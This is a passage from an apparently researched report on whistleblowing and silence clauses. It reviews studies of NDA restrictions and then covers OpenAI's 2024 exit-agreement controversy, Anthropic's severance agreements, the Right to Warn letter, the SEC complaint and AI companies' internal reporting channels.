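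The section of each review on the employer's faults became about 8 per cent longer, while the section on its merits did not grow. Mentions of harassment and bullying rose by 22 per cent, from roughly 1.9 to 2.3 per cent of reviews. Employees who posted critical reviews also became less likely to hide their job titles, which suggests that they felt safer. The version published in a scientific journal in 2026 had similar results. The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) reports that ratings fell by about 6 per cent and mentions of harassment rose by 24 per cent.

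It is less clear that the contracts themselves made the difference. The laws also protected employees from retaliation for speaking out, and the study can't separate the effect of that protection from the effect of the limits on NDAs. Newspapers wrote more about NDAs in the year before the laws took effect, and accounting for this coverage reduced the estimated effects by 20 to 27 per cent. Some employees may have learned only from the news that they were free to speak. On the other hand, the laws may have had a larger effect on riskier kinds of speech, since Glassdoor reviews are anonymous and people with NDAs could already post them at some risk.

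Complaints to government agencies are closer to the warnings in this history. Sockin and colleagues estimated that sexual harassment charges filed with the federal agency for employment discrimination rose by 26 per cent. They also estimated a 43 per cent rise in complaint-prompted inspections by the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), but this estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. The pandemic also gave workers new reasons to complain about safety. *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety*, by Cheng, Li and Yang, compared individual facilities and found a statistically significant increase in inspections prompted by whistleblowers.

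Journalists heard more as well. Holstead and colleagues compared companies headquartered in the three states with companies elsewhere from 2018 to 2021. After the laws, the business press published more articles about companies in the three states, especially negative articles and those about legal trouble, and more of the articles cited employees as sources. Coverage of earnings and other financial matters did not change, which supports the explanation that the laws led employees to speak, since the laws did not free anyone to discuss finances. But the increase came only from companies that already received a lot of press attention, and mainly from those with many employees, where a source is harder to identify. The results suggest that such laws would do little to bring dangers at small, little-known companies to the attention of the press.

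In an early draft, deHaan and colleagues studied whether workplaces became safer in thirteen states that restricted NDAs between 2018 and 2020. They compared each company's sites there with its own sites in other states. Injuries and safety violations fell at the sites in the states with new laws, and employers filled vacancies about 2 per cent faster. But the researchers counted injuries rather than injuries per hour worked, and hours also fell, so part of the improvement may reflect less work. Sockin and colleagues also describe the laws outside the three states they studied as almost entirely about sexual harassment. It isn't obvious why such laws would prevent injuries, unless they made employees more willing to speak about other matters too.

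The laws may also have had harmful effects. Chen, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market*, found that start-ups affected by laws weakening NDAs hired fewer women and raised less venture capital, although they promoted more women. They attribute the drop in hiring to employers' fear of lawsuits. Cho, Rhee and Kretschmer (2025), in *Protected but Punished?*, found that companies with a history of misconduct may cut wages when the law strengthens protection for whistleblowers, and they link the cuts largely to NDAs and other secrecy terms.

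### Who exposes fraud

Employees exposed more large corporate frauds than the auditors or the SEC did, according to Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*. They examined every reported fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who had brought each one to light:

| Who revealed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 19% |
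| Industry regulators | 16% |
| Media | 14% |
| Auditors | 14% |
| SEC | 6% |

People with an explicit duty to look for fraud found only 35 per cent of the cases before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and slightly more than half afterwards. In the version published in 2010, Dyck and colleagues attributed the pattern partly to access to information and partly to rewards. Employees already know about fraud that an auditor would have to discover, but most have little to gain by revealing it.

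The sample includes only frauds that somebody exposed, so it misses any that a silence clause kept hidden. The percentages therefore measure how exposed frauds came to light, not what share of all frauds employees reveal.

### The cost of losing a job

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) used changes in unemployment benefits to measure how much the fear of dismissal discourages reports. Higher benefits reduce the financial loss from losing a job, so they should lead to more complaints if fear of dismissal keeps workers quiet. After large increases in benefits, workers did file more safety complaints with the regulator. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so at least some of the extra complaints were valid. The effect was concentrated in firms with poor employee relations and weak internal controls, where retaliation is more likely.

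An earlier version, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimated that a law which completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would increase complaints by 36.9 per cent. If so, fear of dismissal suppresses about 27 of every 100 complaints that workers would otherwise make. This figure extrapolates from changes in unemployment benefits to a law that doesn't exist. Dismissal is only one form of retaliation, and unemployment benefits don't repair a damaged reputation or compensate someone like Daniel Kokotajlo for lost equity.

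Some employees stay silent because they don't know they can report to a regulator, or doubt that it would act. Regulators increasingly issue press releases to reach them, and Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, found that these brought in more tips from whistleblowers at similar workplaces. Press releases cost a regulator very little and work without any change to employees' contracts, though a worker who believes her contract forbids a tip may still not send one.

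### Complaints that stay inside the company

Many companies prefer employees to report problems internally. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) examines what happens when they do, using an unusually good dataset of nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. According to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, the reports came from NAVEX Global, which sells telephone and web reporting systems.

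In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), Stubben and Welch found that companies whose employees used internal reporting systems more tended to face fewer lawsuits and pay less in settlements. They concluded that a large number of reports does not necessarily mean a company has many problems, and can instead reflect managers' efforts to deal with problems early. A board that treats an absence of hotline reports as a sign of safety may therefore be making the same mistake as an outsider who interprets employees' silence that way.

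But good managers might both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons, so the correlation doesn't prove that the hotline helped. Lawsuits are also an unreliable measure of success, because a company will face fewer of them whether it fixes the fault an employee reported or uses the report to find her and buy her silence. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need to know whether the danger was gone.

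### Mistaken and self-interested reports

Employers worry that stronger protection will encourage bad reports. An employee who expects to be fired for poor work could make an accusation to delay it. Rewards could tempt people to gamble on weak claims, which would cost innocent companies money and take investigators away from better cases.

The evidence from fraud cases is fairly reassuring about rewards for whistleblowers. Dyck and colleagues found that payments for exposing fraud against the government brought more cases to light without increasing frivolous lawsuits. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, studied the effects of appeals-court decisions that had increased the financial incentives to sue under the False Claims Act. Larger incentives led to more lawsuits, and the government joined a larger share of them. If the money had mainly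 attracted opportunists, that share would probably have fallen. However, whistleblowers under this law have to file a lawsuit, and most will need a lawyer willing to take the case. Rewards for confidential messages to a regulator, which take much less effort, might attract weaker claims.

The results for safety complaints support the same conclusion, since higher unemployment benefits increased both complaints and the number of violations found. These results don't show that most reports are correct, because extra reports can uncover more violations even if many of them are wrong. An honest employee can misread a test. Legal protection for reasonable belief deliberately covers some mistakes, because an employee who has to be certain before she speaks may wait until after an accident.

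### From common misconduct to rare catastrophes

None of these studies measured whether a silence clause prevented a warning of mass death. Their findings make it likely that contracts and the fear of dismissal suppress some such warnings, but can't show how many. Researchers can compare thousands of safety complaints across states, but disasters that happen once in a generation are too rare for such comparisons, and researchers can't count the disasters that a timely warning prevented.

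The evidence on workplace safety is the closest to catastrophic risk, because it concerns physical danger and inspectors can check the complaints. But it comes from dangers that the law already covers, and the state laws would have done little for an engineer with secret test results about a lawful product. She may also be easy to identify, because few people know the results. A harassment victim can describe what happened to her without revealing any technology.

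Rarity also increases the share of warnings that are mistaken. Suppose employees report 80 per cent of real faults and mistakenly report about 2 per cent of sound products. If one product in ten has a fault, 1,000 products will generate 80 correct warnings and 18 mistaken ones. If the fault is catastrophic and only one product in a thousand has it, employees with the same accuracy will generate an average of 0.8 correct warnings and about 20 mistaken ones, so only about one warning in 26 will be right.

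It may still be worth checking every warning when one missed fault could kill thousands of people. But because so few are right, there is reason to send them first to someone who can test them in confidence, and to ask for specific evidence. If requiring a repeatable test result cut false alarms from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent without deterring correct warnings, more than one warning in four would be right.

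## OpenAI's exit agreements, 2017 to 2024

In May 2024, former OpenAI employees leaked hundreds of pages of exit papers to Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, who published the main documents. These include both the silence clauses and the emails OpenAI used to press people into signing them, which researchers rarely see together.

Since at least 2017, OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI was then a non-profit, and one person who worked there that year reported having no equity to lose. The threat to take away equity dates from 2019, when OpenAI set up a company that could pay staff partly in equity.

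### What leavers had to sign

OpenAI's staff received "units", which entitled them to a share of future profits and often made up most of their pay. A quarter of a grant normally vested after one year and the rest in monthly instalments over the next three. The rules were in OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governed a holding company for the equity. Anyone who left had 60 days to sign a general release of claims. Otherwise the company would cancel all their units, including vested ones, and they would have to return any money the units had already paid. That clause covered lawsuits and did not mention criticism.

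OpenAI's 25-paragraph "General Release" (OpenAI, 2024) itself contained the employee's promise of silence. Under paragraph 1, an employee who signed kept the vested units she already had and received no severance pay.

In paragraph 6 of the exit agreement, the departing employee gave up every legal claim she had against OpenAI so far, including claims about whistleblowing, retaliation and fraud. California law normally excludes from a release like this any claims that a person doesn't know she has, so in paragraph 7 she waived that protection too. If she found out a year later that a manager had sidelined her for raising a safety concern, she could sue only if the law didn't allow employees to waive that kind of claim.

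Paragraph 14, the non-disparagement clause, banned "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" made in a way "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The ban had no end date and no exception for true statements, and also protected OpenAI's directors, staff and investors. The same paragraph forbade her to interfere with the company's relationships with employees, suppliers and investors. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* interpreted this as a ban on almost anything that might hurt the business. Jacob Hilton, a former employee who had signed, thought the wording only stopped people from taking OpenAI's business contacts.

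Under paragraph 10, a departing employee had to keep the agreement's terms secret "now and forever". She could tell her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and close family, but she was liable if any of them told someone else. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, reported that even acknowledging the agreement would break it. The published version is worded slightly more narrowly, so she could perhaps have admitted that she had signed something, but not that it stopped her from criticising OpenAI.

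Under paragraph 11, an employee who broke the agreement would owe "all damages OpenAI might incur", with no upper limit. Vox put the company's value at about $80 billion, so a blog post that reduced it by 0.01 per cent would in theory cost its author $8 million. OpenAI would struggle to prove that a post had caused such a loss. It could more easily use the same paragraph to recover anything it had given the employee under the agreement, including equity. Paragraph 1 described the employee's own units as something OpenAI was giving her in exchange for her promises, so OpenAI could claim them if she broke one.

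A carve-out in the agreement let her file charges with any state or federal agency, give it information and take part in its investigations. In this respect OpenAI treated its staff better than D. E. Shaw had. But she gave up any money an agency might win on her behalf, and had to notify the human resources department of any court or agency order that required her to speak. Congress is not an agency, so the carve-out did not clearly cover a conversation with a senator's staff. It was also of limited use to someone worried about something dangerous but legal, since no American agency in 2024 had the job of approving new AI models.

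### Seven days to decide

The holding company's rules gave departing employees 60 days to sign the release, but the release itself became void if they did not sign it within seven. One employee asked for another week to review it, and OpenAI's representative replied that the company required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was warned that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity". Vox found that most people gave in.

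One former employee refused to sign and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him papers with a different threat, that he would be ineligible for future tender offers. Staff at a private company can usually sell their equity only in sales the company arranges, such as tender offers. The holding company's rules gave OpenAI complete discretion over who took part. It could exclude someone without going to court, leaving that person to start any legal dispute, and still say truthfully that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity.

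The clauses were more effective together than separately. A new employee had little reason to worry about one line mentioning a release in a pile of joining papers. By the time she left, much of her wealth might be in units. She then learned that the release included a lifelong non-disparagement promise, and had a week to find a lawyer. Once she signed, the secrecy clause barred her from warning colleagues still at OpenAI, so the next person to leave was just as unprepared. She also had to stay on good terms with OpenAI until it let her sell. Any dispute would go to a private arbitrator in San Francisco rather than a jury. Even if the arbitrator struck out the non-disparagement clause, the rest of the agreement would stand.

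### The price of speaking

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign the exit agreement, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million. He had posted that he left after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI, meaning AI that is generally smarter than people.

Suppose an employee with $2 million in units thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of losing them if she signs and later criticises the company:

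> expected cost = 0.10 × $2,000,000 = $200,000

This figure excludes legal fees. The agreement made the loser pay both sides' fees, so if each side spent $150,000, losing would cost her another $300,000 and the expected cost would rise to $230,000. If she won, she would recover her fees, but she would first need the money to pay them.

A lawyer could tell her that the clause is probably unenforceable, and she could still face a 10 per cent risk. She might think there is a 50 per cent chance that OpenAI would act against her and a 20 per cent chance that it would win if it did, which multiply to 10 per cent. If she would give up $50,000 for the freedom to speak, even a 2.5 per cent risk is enough to offset that.

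The expected cost also understates how much the risk would bother most people, because losing nearly everything hurts more than losing the same sum from a large fortune. Economists often assume that each doubling of wealth is worth the same to a person. On that assumption, the most she would pay to avoid the risk is:

> payment = W × [1 − (1 − s)^p]

Here *W* is her total wealth, *s* is the share of it at risk, and *p* is the chance of losing that share. If she has $2.5 million, including $2 million in units, *s* is 0.8 and the answer is about $372,000, nearly twice the expected cost. She would bear all of that cost, while most of the benefit of a useful warning would go to other people.

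Kokotajlo's position was worse than the one in this example. Under its written terms, OpenAI would cancel the units of anyone who did not sign within 60 days, and Piper reported that Kokotajlo believed he had given up a huge sum. His expected loss was therefore close to the full $2 million.

There were good reasons to doubt that the agreement was enforceable. A contract normally requires each side to give something, and OpenAI was offering employees what they had already earned. OpenAI could reply that employees had agreed on joining to sign a release or lose their units, but agreeing to release legal claims does not commit someone to silence. The 2024 version also seems to have lacked the statement about unlawful acts that California requires, although it mentioned sexual harassment and abuse. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested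 equity was "egregious and unusual".

An employee with a week to decide could not be sure that an arbitrator would agree. She also could not ask former colleagues how OpenAI had treated them, because they had promised to keep the terms secret.

### From the first article to the memo

Piper published her first article on Friday 17 May 2024. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who led a safety team with him, had resigned that week. Leike's first public message was just "I resigned." Piper argued that the exit agreement explained why former staff said so little about why they left. The agreement can't explain every silence, since Leike publicly criticised OpenAI's attitude to safety the same day her article appeared.

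After the article appeared, OpenAI told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. People close to the company said this was a change from the policy as they understood it. When Piper asked OpenAI whether this was a change, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

On Saturday Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised on social media for the provision about cancelling equity. He wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision had been in place since 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. He took the blame for not catching it sooner.

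Vox published the documents on 22 May 2024. Kwon and Diane Yoon, the vice-president for people, had signed an exit letter that gave the employee 60 days to sign a release in order to keep vested units. The release carried the name of Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer. Altman had signed the holding company's agreement, dated 10 April 2023, in three places. Altman and other executives answered employees' questions about the contract at a meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024).

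Gizmodo concluded that the documents suggested Altman did know. His signature makes him responsible for the agreement, but is weaker evidence of what he had read. The cancellation clause is about fifty pages into a dense legal document and doesn't mention non-disparagement, and chief executives often sign papers they leave to their lawyers. Kwon would find it harder to say he hadn't known, because the letter he signed was short and stated the condition in one plain sentence. OpenAI's staff had also been using the threat in emails that spring. OpenAI did not answer when Vox asked whether Altman's statement contradicted the documents.

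Some former staff did not believe Altman. In April 2025, twelve of them asked a federal judge for permission to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). One of them, Todor Markov, declared that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew of the exit agreements. This is an allegation, and Markov was by then working for Anthropic, a competitor.

On 23 May, OpenAI promised former employees in a memo quoted by CNBC that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. Under that promise, Kokotajlo kept the equity he had expected to lose. OpenAI also removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released former staff from existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". A mutual clause also bars the company from criticising the employee. OpenAI could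 have released these employees too, but it would still have been barred from criticising them while they were free to criticise it.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered "a majority" of former employees. Piper later commented that Sutskever had a mutual non-disparagement clause, and that the OpenAI staff who left to found Anthropic probably did too. She added that people who had signed before 2019 did not always receive the release email, but that OpenAI released them if they asked.

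The wording of the emails also varied. OpenAI told one person that it did "not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is not clearly a release. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee who now led research at METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, received an email releasing her from only the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms. She pointed out that both sides had to sign any change to the contract, so the email's legal effect was unclear.

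Former staff were still not free to reveal what they had seen inside the company, because the confidentiality agreement they had signed on joining stayed in force. It covered forecasts, among other information, and forecasting had been Kokotajlo's job.

The promise in the memo also covered only the cancellation of units, so the threat to exclude people from sales remained. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change. In June, it said that current and former employees would have the same access to future sales.

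### How strong is OpenAI's defence?

OpenAI's best argument is that it never cancelled anyone's vested equity, and nobody has produced a case in which it did. But a company that threatens to take people's equity doesn't need to carry out the threat if they sign. By the SEC's reasoning in the KBR case, a clause can do harm even if nobody enforces it, and OpenAI went further than KBR by reminding individual employees what they could lose.

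The company could also argue that other employers use such clauses, as Google DeepMind did, and that severance agreements often require people to keep the terms secret. But someone who refuses an ordinary severance deal gives up a few weeks or months of extra pay, whereas people leaving OpenAI risked years of earnings.

A third argument comes from people who signed. In a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, Barnes wrote that she could not recall fear of financial penalties ever affecting her decisions. She had assumed that the clause did not cover reasonable or factual criticism. In her experience, three other things did more to keep researchers quiet about AI companies: the confidentiality agreements they had signed, the companies' ability to make life harder for them or their colleagues, and their preference for being seen as neutral experts rather than campaigners. Hilton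 thought some people might not even have noticed the clause when they signed.

These comments suggest that the non-disparagement clause may not explain every silence. If Barnes is right about confidentiality, removing the clause did little for someone with an alarming test result. But people willing to discuss the agreement in public are probably less afraid of it than others, so their comments don't show how it affected everyone else. Barnes also said that having signed probably influenced her a little, because she wanted a reputation for keeping her word. A clause can therefore restrain a conscientious person even if she thinks no court would enforce it.

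In OpenAI's defense, it also withdrew the terms quickly, within a week of the first article. But by Kwon's own account, his team had noticed the problem about a month earlier, and OpenAI acknowledged that it should have changed the wording sooner. The month after the withdrawal, current and former staff signed the open letter asking AI companies for a right to warn the public.

### Finding out who could speak

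When people can't say that they have promised to be silent, outsiders can try to identify them by asking who hasn't made that promise. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* proposed a public list of former staff who were free to criticise the company. The name comes from "warrant canaries", statements some internet companies post to say that they have never received a secret government order for customer data. If a company receives an order, it takes the statement down, and readers can guess that one has arrived.

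The list instead added a note when someone said she was free to speak. If two former colleagues say they can speak and a third says nothing, her silence looks more suspicious. Grossman and Milgrom described a similar unravelling among firms.

By the post's estimate, more than 500 people might have signed the agreement, but only five had publicly reported being released from it by about the start of June 2024. At most seven others had said they were never bound by its terms, though the post's count is ambiguous. The post's main concern was former staff who now worked on AI policy or safety testing, including senior people at the US and British government AI safety institutes. Someone who has promised never to criticise OpenAI is in a poor position to judge its models, and the secrecy clause would stop her from declaring the conflict of interest.

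Hilton objected that most of these jobs did not involve publicly criticising companies, and that several required people to give up their equity anyway. He wanted evidence that the agreement had changed what a particular official said before anyone called it a breach of trust. Other commenters replied that such evidence is almost impossible to get, because an official who holds back because of a contract looks the same as one who has no complaint. That difficulty is a good reason to make officials declare such agreements when they take the job, but it does not justify assuming that any particular official signed one. Such assumptions are risky, as the post itself had to remove three people from its examples after they said they had never signed.

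Piper thought the low number of public releases was misleading. About half a dozen former employees she had spoken to before the memo all told her later that OpenAI had released them, and many others confirmed the same. But six people is a small sample, and they were not chosen at random. If OpenAI had left out 40 per cent of former staff, six people chosen at random would all have received a release about 5 per cent of the time (0.6 to the sixth power), rising to about 26 per cent if it had left out 20 per cent. Piper added that she had heard from nobody OpenAI had failed to release, apart from those with mutual clauses.

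Those who had received a release also had reasons not to announce it. Many did not want to join a public controversy. One person noticed that the email ended the ban on criticism but not the duty to keep the agreement secret, so announcing the release might break the contract. He asked OpenAI for permission and got it. Anyone who had the same concern but did not ask would have stayed off the list despite being free to criticise the company.

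### Anthropic's severance agreements

In the summer of 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic had also used secret non-disparagement agreements. Citing private information, he said that the company had offered at least one employee a significant sum to promise never to criticise it or reveal the promise. He knew of no case in which Anthropic had threatened vested equity.

Neel Nanda, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic for six months and left in mid-2022, confirmed that he had signed such an agreement in return for cash. He published its main terms, which differ from OpenAI's in several ways:

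| | OpenAI's release, 2024 | Nanda's agreement with Anthropic, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| What the leaver received | Units already earned | A cash payment |
| Who promised not to criticise | The leaver | Both sides |
| What had to stay secret | The terms and the amount | The terms, the agreement's existence and the circumstances of the departure |
| Exempt reports | Reports to government agencies | Disclosures protected by British law, and reports to police or regulators |
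| Legal advice | Each side paid its own lawyer | Anthropic paid for an independent lawyer of his choice |

Nanda had no equity to lose and did not think Anthropic had treated him badly. He wrote that he had undervalued his freedom to speak and had not seriously considered refusing to sign. After Habryka's claim, he asked Anthropic to release him from the promise and the secrecy requirement, and the company agreed.

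Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the company had never tied such agreements to vested equity. He said it had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. It had been removing them since 1 June because it had come to believe that using them routinely conflicted with its mission. Anyone who had signed could now say so, and Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns.

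McCandlish also said some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Habryka disputed this, saying the agreements he knew of plainly forbade it. Nanda's contract supports Habryka's account, since it listed the agreement's existence as confidential. McCandlish then wrote that Anthropic was not claiming it had never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement, and that everyone who had signed one was free to say so.

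Commenters also complained about the timing. Anthropic had begun changing its contracts about a week after OpenAI's memo, but said so publicly only after Habryka's claim. Nobody established how many people had signed, but the number may be small. One employee who left in mid-2023 reported that Anthropic had never offered him such an agreement, and companies usually give severance deals only to some departing employees.

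The scope of the release was also uncertain. McCandlish said that Anthropic would continue to honour its existing obligations, for example under mutual agreements. Anthropic did release Nanda from a mutual agreement, but he had asked it to. Others with mutual agreements could be sure only that they were free to disclose that the agreements existed and to raise safety concerns.

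## The Right to Warn letter and the reporting channels that followed, 2024 to 2026

In May 2024 OpenAI released most former employees from their promise never to criticise it, but not from their duty to keep its information confidential. On 4 June, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a letter asking for relief from both restrictions. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees. All four current OpenAI employees and two of the former ones signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of an AI company to sign by name. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known scientists in the field, endorsed the letter.

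### What the signatories wanted

The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower law focuses on illegal acts, while many of the dangers that worried them were not yet regulated. Under their confidentiality agreements, they could raise those dangers only with the companies that might be failing to address them.

In July 2023 OpenAI made a safety pledge to the White House. The Washington Post later reported that the company rushed the safety tests of its GPT-4o model to meet a May 2024 release date, and quoted an OpenAI representative who said the company had "squeezed" them into a week. *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024), a Post story reprinted by the Press Herald, reports that OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The pledge was voluntary, so even if the tests were inadequate, an employee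 who complained would have struggled to name a law that OpenAI had broken.

The letter asked companies to adopt four principles. Under the first, a company would not make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by "hindering" a vested economic benefit. "Hindering" is broader than "cancelling", so the principle would probably also cover OpenAI's threat to exclude people from sales of equity. It applies only to criticism about risk, so a company could still forbid former employees from ridiculing its managers.

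Under Principle 2, a company would provide a "verifiably anonymous" way for employees to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. "Verifiably" presumably means that employees could check that they are anonymous instead of trusting the company's assurance. The independent organisation matters because a board may share the chief executive's wish to launch a product, and a regulator may not understand the test results.

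Principle 3 would let employees raise concerns with the public as well, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property. A researcher could say in an interview that her company tests its models too quickly, but she could not publish its training methods as evidence.

Principle 4 goes further and would commit a company not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. The signatories accepted that nobody should release such information unnecessarily, and that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists. Until such a process existed, they wanted employees to remain free to raise their concerns publicly.

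### The objection about leaks

The obvious objection to principle 4 is that it invites employees to leak secrets. Evidence that a model is dangerous may also show competitors how the company trained it, or criminals how to get around its safeguards. If the employee misread a test, the company can't take the information back. Warnings about rare catastrophes are especially likely to be mistaken, so protecting every sincere leaker would mean protecting many who are wrong.

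The reply is that a company can largely avoid such leaks by building a working reporting channel, because employees would then have to try it first. Employees can often give a useful warning without revealing the most sensitive details. A company's promise not to retaliate would not bind prosecutors, who could still charge someone with stealing trade secrets.

This only partly answers the objection, because the letter leaves open who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. Suppose a board investigates an engineer's report, repeats her test and concludes that the model is safe. The board will think the process worked, but the engineer may think it failed and that she is now free to publish. The proposal would be safer if the independent organisation could rule on such disputes as well as receive concerns.

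OpenAI responded that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate. It also pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and to a Safety and Security Committee led by board members, as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported. The hotline had opened in April, before OpenAI's staff signed the letter. Neither the hotline nor the committee, which then included chief executive Sam Altman, was the independent organisation that the signatories had requested.

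Some signatories said they feared retaliation, given the history of such cases in the industry. Those who gave their names seem to have kept working in the field. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, Nanda still runs a research team at Google DeepMind, Jacob Hilton heads the Alignment Research Center, and William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler work at Anthropic. Their careers are weak evidence about the risk to the six anonymous signatories, who may have had more reason to fear retaliation.

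### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024 the public learned that OpenAI whistleblowers had also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Their lawyer wrote in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* (Kohn, 2024) that OpenAI's agreements clearly violated the Dodd-Frank Act and might also violate laws against obstruction of justice. In the complaint, the whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate the agreements and any misconduct the agreements might have deterred employees from disclosing.

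A follow-up letter to the SEC's chairman, dated 1 July, alleged that employees needed OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. It also alleged that the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, and that employees had to waive whistleblower rewards. The SEC had already used Rule 21F-17 to penalise KBR for a similar consent requirement and Monolith for a similar waiver.

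The exit agreement Vox published supports only part of this. It allowed departing staff to give information to any agency, but required them to give up any money an agency might win for them. The allegation about consent must therefore rest on a different document, perhaps an earlier version or the confidentiality agreement employees signed when they joined.

OpenAI answered that it had removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who has long campaigned for whistleblowers, was not satisfied. In a letter to Altman on 1 August, Grassley (2024) asked for copies of the revised agreements and details of any SEC investigation since 2023. He also asked how many employees had sought to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had let them. An honest answer would have been a direct test of the allegation about consent.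 Press Herald reported that Grassley's staff had requested documents twice in July without receiving them.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that its policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any government agency, and that it had voided the non-disparagement provisions "for all current and former employees" in May. The company's memo that month had made an exception for mutual agreements. Altman also said that OpenAI had dropped its right to cancel vested equity. None of these statements addressed the alleged waiver of rewards or whether employees had previously needed permission to contact an agency.

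No SEC action against OpenAI over the agreements has become public. That doesn't clear OpenAI, because the agency rarely announces that it is investigating, or that it has decided not to, and it generally has five years to seek a penalty. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) observed in March that the SEC had put less emphasis on enforcing Rule 21F-17. The SEC has not abandoned the rule, since Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) includes the Foot Locker penalty. The whistleblowers' claims about OpenAI remain allegations, although the published exit agreement makes their claim about rewards plausible.

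### The channels the companies built

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* forbids retaliation and confirms that employees may report to government agencies, including the SEC and California's attorney general. The 2024 edition told employees to use whichever channel they found most comfortable. The 2026 edition, dated 12 January, has a separate section on AI safety and invites reports of problems it doesn't list.

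Anthropic was slower to publish a whistleblowing policy. In late 2025 it told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, that it had one but had not made it public. That December it published rules for reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will test and safeguard more capable models. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) treated these rules as only part of a whistleblowing policy. Employees with other safety concerns would have to rely on channels that Anthropic had described more briefly.

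Anthropic had promised in its scaling policy since October 2024 that employees could report breaches anonymously to its Responsible Scaling Officer, and that it would not use non-disparagement clauses to stop people from raising safety concerns or from revealing that a clause existed. The second promise gave the signatories most of what they wanted from principle 1.

By early 2026 the two companies had published the following:

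| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What staff can report | Misconduct of any kind and AI safety concerns | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Who receives reports | A manager, human resources, the legal team or the hotline | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or board members if the report is about that officer |
| Anonymous reports | Yes, through the hotline | Yes |
| Reports to outsiders | Government agencies | Protected, according to its answers to the Future of Life Institute |
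| What is public | The policy | The part on the Responsible Scaling Policy |

Every recipient in the table except OpenAI's hotline works for the company or sits on its board. Lawyers on the legal team represent the company, not the employee who brings them a concern. OpenAI tells contractors to go first to their own employer unless the matter involves OpenAI's employees or is an emergency. Read literally, that could send a contractor who finds a dangerous flaw in a model to a firm that depends on OpenAI for business.

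Google DeepMind and Meta differ because their staff can use reporting systems that large listed companies built for ordinary misconduct. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires such companies to accept anonymous employee complaints about accounting. Google's code of conduct also offers a helpline for other concerns and tells staff they can report suspected violations of law to a government agency. The code does not similarly encourage them to warn an agency about a danger that breaks no law.

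Meta's record shows why reporting channels are not enough if silence clauses remain. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* names Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Meta policy director, among the people behind major revelations about technology firms. In March 2025 an arbitrator granted Meta an emergency order that stopped her from promoting her memoir, because her severance agreement contained a non-disparagement clause. Meta said the book mixed old claims with false accusations.

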